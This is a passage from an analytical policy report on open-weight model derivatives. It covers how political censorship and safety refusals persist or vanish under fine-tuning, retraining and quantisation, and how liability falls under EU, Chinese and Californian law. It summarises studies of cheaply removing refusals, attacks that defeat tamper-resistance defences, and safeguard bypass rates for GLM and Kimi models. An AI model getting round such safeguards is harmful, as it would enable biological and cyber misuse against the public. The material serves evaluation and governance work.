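The same researchers, Ito and Takaguchi, later tested Qwen derivatives from Southeast Asia in *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*, using questions from the same source and adding an AI judge to catch evasive answers. The original Qwen model followed official narratives most closely, and several derivatives did so less. Together, the two studies suggest that fine-tuning for a foreign market tends to weaken the restriction, but by an amount that varies too much to predict from the model's label.

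A single model can also be restricted on some subjects and not on others. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower, a Ugandan model fine-tuned from Qwen-3, each question three times in Luganda. Sunflower's answers were balanced on Taiwanese history but followed Beijing's line on other subjects, for example by deflecting criticism on the grounds that standards can't be compared between cultures. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* adds that Sunflower softens criticism of Uganda's own government. The softening could come from Qwen-3 or from the Ugandan developers' training, and telling which would require asking Qwen-3 the same questions in Luganda.

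Fine-tuning can lead a model to identify itself as another model without adopting that model's political answers. In *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, researchers trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large chat model, on 1,000 everyday answers written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with all mentions of models and companies removed. The trained model identified itself as Claude in 40% of replies to questions about its identity, compared with 4% after training on answers written by people. Yet it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its replies about the island, while Claude described Taiwan's status as contested. These figures are rough because the political test had only 20 questions and the researchers trained each model once, but they suggest that a buyer shouldn't rely on asking a model who made it.

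Almost nothing is public about large commercial derivatives of Kimi or DeepSeek, including Composer 2, so a company that builds on either model has to check for the restrictions itself by comparing its finished product with the exact version it started from. This comparison costs much less than the fine-tuning.

### Deliberate retraining

Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 to remove its political censorship and released the new model in 2025 as R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and built a training set of 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 their 10,030 questions through Perplexity's API, and it never refused to answer or gave stock patriotic statements. A well-funded company can therefore remove this behaviour almost completely, at least as measured by these questions.

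Retraining R1, which has 671 billion parameters, was expensive. Naseh and colleagues consider retraining a model of that size beyond academic budgets. The retraining may also have reduced accuracy. The team compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of the questions with answers they had induced the original R1 to give. OpenAI's o3, used as a judge, rated the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%.

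In one answer, R1 1776 described the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, although he did sign the charter. Such an answer would pass any test that checks only for refusals or official talking points, and a reader who distrusts Chinese censorship might be especially inclined to believe it.

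These comparisons show which of two answers an AI judge preferred, not how many errors either model made. Naseh and colleagues compared Perplexity's model with their own method of getting answers from R1, so they had some stake in the outcome. Perplexity says R1 1776 kept the original's reasoning ability. That may be true, but a model can solve equations as well as before and still invent details about a dissident's life. Someone who buys a model advertised as uncensored should have a specialist check the names, dates and events in its answers.

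Retraining can add restrictions as well as remove them. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, mentions cases in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates where local developers adapted Chinese models to censor human rights content or promote a narrower view of rights. If a derivative is more restricted than its parent, the additional restrictions came from whoever modified it.

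### Quantised copies

Rounding a model's weights can apparently undo some of the work of removing censorship. Perplexity also published a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 based on Llama. When Rager and colleagues searched this model for forbidden subjects, it resisted censorship at full precision, but an 8-bit version again refused requests on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. Perplexity had found its model free of political censorship, but had tested it with a fixed set of questions.

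Rager and colleagues' result doesn't establish its cause, but rounding is a plausible explanation. Retraining often changes each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes while preserving the much larger effects of the original training. If this explanation is right, a quantised copy of an unmodified Chinese model should keep its restrictions, and an unexpected change is most likely in a lightly retrained model. The evidence comes from one model at one level of precision, and the search identifies which subjects the model refuses but doesn't measure how often users would encounter a refusal.

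A company should test the file it will run. A favourable result for R1 1776 at full precision doesn't cover an 8-bit copy that a volunteer has uploaded under almost the same name. Hosting companies may also quantise a model to save memory, so a customer renting access should ask which precision the host uses and repeat the test if that changes.

### When the refusals go but the slant remains

A derivative can lose its refusals and still give slanted answers. Refusals mostly come from post-training, which further training can reverse, but slant can also come from the pretraining text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training on text that has been through state censorship. A model trained on such text may be less likely to express the views that censors deleted, even if no one trained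 it to refuse.

Colville and colleagues found this kind of slant in versions of DeepSeek that independent developers had altered so they would stop refusing questions. The altered models answered, but their answers still followed what the Chinese government calls "public opinion guidance", which means choosing what information people receive as well as withholding some of it. The researchers tested models from ten companies, including Chinese originals and derivatives, and found none completely free of such guidance. They say developers who built on Chinese models "struggled" to remove it.

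Their report is qualitative, so it gives examples but no rates. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works to counter foreign influence campaigns, funded it. "Completely free" is also a very strict standard. A model could fail it with one flattering paragraph about Chinese diplomacy, and American models would presumably fail an equivalent test for American views. But the finding is consistent with the behavior of Conmy's student model, which denied documented facts, and the Japanese derivative, which repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan.

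A seller's claim that a model is "uncensored" should therefore be read as a claim about refusals unless the seller has also checked the content of the answers. To check this, a reviewer needs a list of established facts on each subject and should mark which ones the answers include, omit or contradict. The check must also cover Chinese, because Conmy found that the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 was surprisingly honest in English but far more censored when he translated the same questions into Chinese. A developer who retrained and tested such a model only in English could sell it in good faith as unrestricted even if it still censored answers in Chinese.

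## How to judge whether safety safeguards survive modification

Most open-weight models are trained to refuse requests that could lead to serious misuse, but they still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. Some researchers and developers have instead tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material. Restoring missing knowledge is usually harder than removing refusals, so anyone judging a modified model needs to know which approach the original developer used.

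Suppose two models refuse to explain how to make a virus more infectious. One was trained on virology papers during pretraining and later trained to refuse. Someone who trains the refusal away can get the contents of those papers with little more effort. The other model was never trained on the papers, so without its refusal it gives a vague or wrong answer. To make it dangerous, someone would have to train it on virology, which takes the right texts and enough expertise to choose them.

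Counting refusals doesn't show whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge or has it but refuses to provide it. Testers have to test for the knowledge itself, usually with harmless questions from a closely related area of the science, and repeat the test after further training.

### Why refusals wear off

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and only adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can remove the wrapper. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that small amounts of fine-tuning weakened chat models' refusals, even when the training examples were harmless.

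O'Brien and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned their own models on ordinary encyclopedia text. They had protected some of the models with circuit breaking, which disrupts how an already trained model internally processes a dangerous subject. The protection quickly stopped working, although the encyclopedia text had nothing to do with biological threats.

A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer emails could weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. It can check by sending the same harmful requests to the parent model and to its own version. If its own version refuses less often, the company can add safety examples to its training data or put a filter in its serving layer.

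Deliberate removal is more thorough. Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a version of it to comply with unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). That version refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from a recent Zhipu model at a few thousand dollars. The committee regards Chinese models as a security threat, so it has a reason to stress how easily people can misuse them, but the figure is believable. A small criminal group could easily afford it.

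Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until the attacks fail. The best-known method of this type is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Deep Ignorance* leaves TAR out of its comparisons because earlier tests found that it struggled against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks that the defenders had not simulated succeeded 16% to 97% of the time against models with such defences, compared with under 10% when nobody attacked them. These attacks needed no more data or money than the defenders had planned for.

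### Leaving the knowledge out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats. They used a keyword list to flag documents containing at least two suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, which came to about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller, more specialised set used in the final stage. In a looser version, they ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the final stage and restored those it rated harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

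The team measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could game the test by always picking the longest answer, which scored 46%, when random guessing would score 25%. So the team discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

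Then, to simulate an attack, the researchers trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning didn't affect the filtered models' scores.

Computing power would not stop a real attacker. The longest run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which probably cost a hundred dollars or so to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add very little to the cost. They expect data to be the larger obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain nothing truly dangerous. An attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help, though O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody understands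 well how the effect of such a dataset depends on the effort put into it. A state weapons programme presumably already has the texts and the experts, so filtering would hardly slow it down.

A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. In a separate test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the team combined the passages with further training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right passage gets limited extra help from the model. This is less reassuring for a long project in which the model has to connect many facts than for a single fact.

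The most serious challenge to the study is *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), in which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked the published *Deep Ignorance* models again, using a much shorter attack of 293 training steps. Normally, the attack brought the filtered model to 45% on new questions and the unfiltered one to 60%. After a preparation step that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 54% on new questions and matched the unfiltered model on the questions it had trained on. The team could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge.

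Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect". This is stronger than their results support, because a six-point gap remained on new questions, each figure comes from only three runs, and nobody has repeated the comparison over 10,000 steps. The results do show that slow relearning doesn't prove the knowledge is missing. The number of training steps a model withstood is therefore weak evidence on its own, unless the attackers also tried to speed up the training.

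Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to improve on filtering. While they trained small models on filtered text, they paused every 50 steps to push the model away from some of the documents they had removed. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject. They then counted how much medical text each model had to read before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results in millions of tokens:

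| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then erasing knowledge after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression raised the attacker's burden threefold in the smallest model and twentyfold in the largest. If that trend continued, the method could matter a good deal for models of ordinary size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about fifteen or twenty books' worth of text. The figure can't be compared with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well it answers exam questions.

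Developers of specialised biology models already filter training data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose makers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, whose makers excluded many viral proteins. Both groups did so before anyone had measured how well filtering resists tampering in such models.

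### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that before releasing the weights, the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach OpenAI's High risk level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would noticeably advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

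Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused requests. On one of four internal tests, it scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, and it scored lower than o3 on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

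In 2025, extra training on a large budget could remove the model's refusals but hardly improved its hacking. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and every version failed all the simulated network attacks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology text from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving seems to have achieved little, since GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the data. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, because a model can presumably learn most of a subject from half of the texts about it.

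The comparison with other open models is less certain. Wallace and colleagues did not give DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could make them do. They also warn that restoring the filtered documents might have made GPT-OSS more dangerous than their methods did. Still, more developers should run tests like this, because most safety results for open models describe the model as released, and an attacker has no reason to leave it unmodified.

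### What governments found in GLM and Kimi

CAISI, the US government's testing body, ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2, released by Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai) in June 2026, on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks. But it never refused any of 10 tasks that asked it to write working code to exploit a software flaw. These tasks included no criminal backstory. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

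The American models had an advantage in that comparison because CAISI tested them with their companies' filters on, and a download would not include those filters. CAISI also notes that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts well, so GLM-5.2's refusal results are a best case.

The British and American institutes published joint tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July, shortly before Moonshot planned to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never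 gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting a simulated network attack, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result suggests a threat to small, badly protected companies but is little evidence of the risk to a well-run bank. Moonshot has since published the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

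Zhipu was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

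Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and keeps its weights closed, so the comparison suits their employer. But others agree about the model's ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for any openly available model.

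### Why capability changes the stakes

Safeguards against helping with an attack matter little in a model that can't plan one. In August 2025, GPT-OSS failed every simulated network attack it tried without hints, but less than a year later Kimi K3 completed one. Safeguards that were unnecessary in the older model would prevent real harm in the newer one, and they are no harder to remove.

Wallace and colleagues justified the release of GPT-OSS partly by its marginal risk, meaning how much it added to what existing open models could already do. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, makes the same point about Chinese models and recommends that governments judge them by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. That seems right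 for safeguards, because an attack on a hospital does the same harm whether or not a better American model exists.

A closed model's safeguards can give defenders time to make repairs, but only about half a year at the current pace. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similar strengths. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

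Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. This makes cyber safeguards difficult to design, because a security team testing its own network and a criminal attacking it may send the same request. Filtering the training data probably can't solve the problem. Most failures in the GPT-OSS tests came from a lack of general skill, which suggests that hacking ability depends on programming and planning. A developer could hardly filter those out and still have a model worth releasing.

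Attackers have begun to use open models, but their attacks don't prove that lost safeguards were the cause. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker may not have needed to remove any safeguards, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both helped with offensive tasks as released. As with political restrictions, a tester should first check that the original model had the safeguard.

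### Could a political omission be made to last?

Political refusals are about as easy to remove as safety refusals, apparently for the same reason. R1 still contained most of the information about China that it refused to give, and Perplexity removed the refusals when it retrained the model as R1 1776. The evidence on both kinds of refusal suggests that a trained value is easy to remove if the model already contains the information it withholds, and harder if the model lacks that information and the missing material is rare or secret.

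Filtering training data seems to work less well on general attitudes than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If the same is true of politics, which nobody appears to have tested, a government could not rely on filtering to make a model favor its views, though it might still be able to keep the model from learning about a particular event.

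No published experiment has tried this, so the rest is inference from the biology results. Filtering looks feasible because documents about the 1989 Tiananmen protests contain recognisable names, dates and places, and a keyword filter takes little compute. TC260-003, China's 2024 test document, even barred training on information that the authorities block. But the filter would have to be thorough and work in every language in the training data, because halving the biology text made no visible difference to GPT-OSS.

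Missing political knowledge would be much easier to restore than missing biological knowledge. Anyone outside China can find histories, memoirs and news archives about Tiananmen for little or no money, and they don't need an expert to identify the relevant ones. A user could also give the model an article or connect it to a search engine. A political omission would probably not last long if a developer wanted to restore the facts.

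China's rules also give developers a reason not to leave forbidden subjects out of a model's training data. Under the standard test, a model is expected to refuse forbidden questions, but a model that was never trained on a subject might not recognise questions about it. It might make up an answer instead, which the regulator could find just as unwelcome. Training a model to refuse while leaving its knowledge intact is the safer way to pass, and R1's behaviour is consistent with DeepSeek having done that.

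Still, an omission could last for years if nobody looked for it. Someone who wants a weapon has a reason to remove the safeguard against it, but only someone who knows that an event is missing would try to restore it. A company in Brazil that builds a history tutor on a filtered model would see answers that never mention the event, without refusals or official slogans to signal a problem. Its testers can catch this with the kind of fact list used to detect slanted answers. If the model leaves out the event or invents details, they can give it a reliable article and ask again. If it then answers fully and accurately, it probably lacked the knowledge, and the company can supply the missing texts through training or search. If it still evades the question, it has a trained restriction, which adding history texts alone may not remove.

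## How to assign responsibility for a modified model

When a test shows that a modified model has lost a safeguard or kept an unwanted political restriction, someone has to work out who is responsible. Several parties usually handle a model between its first training run and the answer that causes trouble. For each of them there are two separate questions: whether a regulator can make it comply with rules about the model, and whether an injured person can make it pay. Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, shows the whole chain:

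| Party | In the case of Composer 2 | Must it comply with rules on AI models? | Might it have to pay for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Moonshot AI | Yes, for the model it releases | Yes, if the fault was there at release and a court can reach it |
| Repository | Hugging Face | Hardly, beyond removing illegal files | Rarely, unless it ignored clear warnings |
| Host | Fireworks AI | Mainly for the service it runs | Sometimes, for faults in its service |
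| Modifier | Cursor | In the EU, normally only after a very large change | Yes, if its change caused the harm |
| Deployer | Cursor | Yes, for the finished product | Yes, and usually first |
| User | A programmer | Only with general law | Yes, for deliberate misuse |

A company can hold several of these positions at once, as Cursor does. It can also comply with every rule and still owe compensation to someone who was harmed, because most rules on models concern documents and procedures rather than harm.

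### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said that a modifier becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the modifier counts as the provider if training the new version took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

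The Commission chose a relative threshold because training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. Fine-tuning a large model takes far more computation than fine-tuning a small one on the same data, so a fixed threshold would have caught people merely for working with large models. Under the relative threshold, someone who retrains the whole model becomes a provider if they train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

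Many developers don't publish enough information to make that comparison. If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training computation and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. The fallback for other models can be much stricter than the threshold based on the original computation, which for DeepSeek V3 is about 33 times higher. A modifier who can estimate the original computation therefore has good reason to do so, and the estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30%.

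A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and it needs a copyright policy and a summary only for the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new version does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the repository, is the provider. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and use, and a company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company becomes the model's provider, however little it changed the model.

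### Two worked examples

The European Commission offers a formula that estimates training computation as six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, so it makes sense to count only the 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations and a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^24.

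Suppose someone retrains V3 on 40,000 examples, as many as Perplexity used to remove the political censorship from R1. If each example has 2,000 tokens and training uses each once, that is 80 million tokens and about 1.8 × 10^19 operations. The threshold is some 60,000 times higher, and even the much stricter fallback figure is nearly 1,900 times higher. Yet retraining on that scale can change a model's political behaviour almost completely.

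Composer 2 is at the other extreme. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote on 20 March 2026 that the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the total computation behind Composer 2, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger quoted his post. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also described the figure as a share of the total, but The Decoder applied it to pretraining alone. If Robinson is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's base model, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

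Robinson's figure is a round number from a social media post, but it is plausible. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot has reported training it on roughly 30 trillion tokens in two stages. That took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations, so Robinson's figure implies about 1.8 × 10^25 for Cursor's training. Cursor trained on NVIDIA's B300 processors at 8-bit precision. If they ran at 30% of their top speed, Cursor would have needed about 3,000 of them for the whole seven weeks between Kimi K2.5's release and Composer 2's launch. A company with Cursor's funding could rent that many.

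Later figures support the same conclusion. Cursor built the next version, Composer 2.5, on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint, and according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), 85% of the computation behind that version was Cursor's own.

| | V3, retrained on 40,000 examples | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 5.9 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 1.1 × 10^24 | about 2.0 × 10^24 |
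| Modifier's training | 1.8 × 10^19 | about 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Does the modifier cross it? | No | Yes |

When the original model has no systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. This may exclude the computation a model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement learning, but that would hardly help Cursor. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Even if Cursor had done no further pretraining, all of which counts, it would have had to discard about 96% of what the model produced to fall below the threshold.

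The estimates also suggest that Cursor's Composer 2 exceeds the level of computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission adds the computation used to produce any weights the developer started from to the developer's own. On these figures the total is about 2.3 × 10^25, more than twice the AI Act's level. Even if Robinson's "base" meant only the first of Moonshot's two training stages, the total would still exceed that level, at about 1.2 × 10^25.

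Cursor could reply that its model isn't general-purpose, and the guidelines do exclude models that lack significant generality. Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" and can't write poems, according to The Decoder. I doubt that would settle the matter, since a model built on Kimi can probably do both tolerably well.

### Changes below the threshold

Most modifications fall far below the one-third line, and it is unclear who must keep the model's paperwork accurate after such a change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines answer this. The law firm infers that the original provider stays responsible, except perhaps when the modifier markets the new version under its own name. This reading is hard to apply to open weights, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original developer anything.

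The guidelines also support a different reading. They treat a model's life cycle as the development the provider carries out or commissions, and add that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. On that reading, DeepSeek's duties cover its own versions of V3, and nobody has to document someone else's small fine-tune. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't specify whether to add up a series of small changes, so a company that keeps retraining the same model should keep a running total of its changes.

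*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) criticises the threshold because changes that use little compute can greatly alter a model's behaviour and risks. It reports that respondents raised this problem during the public consultation and that the AI Office acknowledged it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a modification below it made a significant difference.

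Although the gap is large, it matters less for political restrictions than for safety. If Perplexity had crossed the threshold with R1 1776, it would have had to describe its 40,000 prompts, but the Act would not have required it to keep or remove any political behaviour. Someone who removes the refusals from an open model with systemic risk may spend only a few thousand dollars and not become a provider, in which case they would not take on a provider's duty to reduce the risk they have increased.

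Rules on finished systems can cover low-compute changes that the rules on models miss. The EU's new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material covers systems designed for that purpose and, according to Orrick, systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because they lack reasonable and effective safeguards. A company that strips the safeguards from an image model and sells access to it can therefore break the law even if the fine-tuning took only an hour. Similarly, when the rules on high-risk systems take effect, a company will take over the provider's duties if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk, regardless of how much computation it used.

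### The Ultraman judgment and later Chinese cases

In China, the content rules bind whoever offers the service, so the deployer of a modified model has to comply. Chinese courts have also begun to decide who pays when a modified model causes harm, so far mostly in copyright cases. The best known case concerns Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The defendant ran a platform where users could train and share adapters for an open-source image model. One user uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train an adapter, which other users could then add to the base model to produce their own Ultraman images.

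The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled against the platform on 25 September 2024, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision that December, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The platform had to delete the infringing images and adapters and pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the claimant had sought. The court found that the platform should have known about the infringement and had failed to take reasonable care to prevent it. It did not find direct infringement, because users had supplied the pictures and chosen what to publish.

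China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025) lists the facts that created that duty of care. The platform had adapted an open-source model for particular uses, dealt directly with the public, and earned money from memberships. Ultraman was famous, and the infringing pictures appeared on the platform's own pages. An ordinary image model gives somewhat random results, but the adapter reproduced the character reliably, so the platform could foresee how people would use it. Finally, the platform's terms stated that it would not review uploads, yet it blocked the material once the claimant sued, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

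The court contrasted the platform with the provider of the open-source model, which supplies a general foundation and is less directly involved in the business. Just Security's *Open Questions for China’s Open-Source AI Regulation* concludes that modifying a model and making money from it are the key factors in liability. That is a fair reading, but the contrast gives Moonshot or Alibaba little assurance, because the model's original developer was not a defendant and, as Hogan Lovells notes, the court did not divide responsibility among the developer, the platform and the users.

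A later case, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, had the opposite result. On 3 November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai held a user liable for training and publishing an adapter that drew Medusa, a character from a popular Chinese animation. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The court cleared the platform, which had warned its users, set up a complaints system, quickly removed the adapters and improved its screening. A higher court upheld the result, as MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reported in May.

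The two platforms behaved differently, so the judgments don't conflict. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that Chinese courts consistently do not require platforms to check users' training material in advance, but hold a platform liable if it knew or should have known about an infringement and failed to take reasonable care. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied similar reasoning outside copyright. It found a chatbot company not liable for a false answer because the company had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

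Deployers can also face criminal charges. A Shanghai court sentenced the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on foreign models, to four years and eighteen months in prison, respectively, for producing pornography for profit (The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026)). Their appeal began in January 2026, but the court adjourned it to wait for expert opinions on the technology (Zhang's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (2026)). Prosecutors charged the people who built and sold the app, not the foreign companies whose models it used.

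On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an Opinion on AI disputes that gives open-source developers some protection. Courts may excuse a developer that provides code modules free of charge and publicly explains their functions and security risks, according to the text quoted in Huxiu's *最高院出台新规* (2026). Courts should also consider the licence, the developer's safety measures and how much it disclosed, and apply the same factors to later developers. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Opinion takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software generally, so harm alone does not make a provider liable.

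The protection may not cover model weights, because the Opinion refers to "code modules" and a court would have to decide whether a file of weights is one. The protection is also discretionary, and a bare disclaimer in a licence may not count as disclosure. A developer that wants the exemption should probably publish what it knows about how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards, which would also help deployers.

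### SB 1047 and American law

California's legislature made the most comprehensive attempt to hold developers responsible for derivatives of their models. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

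The duty extended to derivatives, including exact copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. The original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless the modifier used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A modifier that met both conditions became the developer of a new model and took on the duties.

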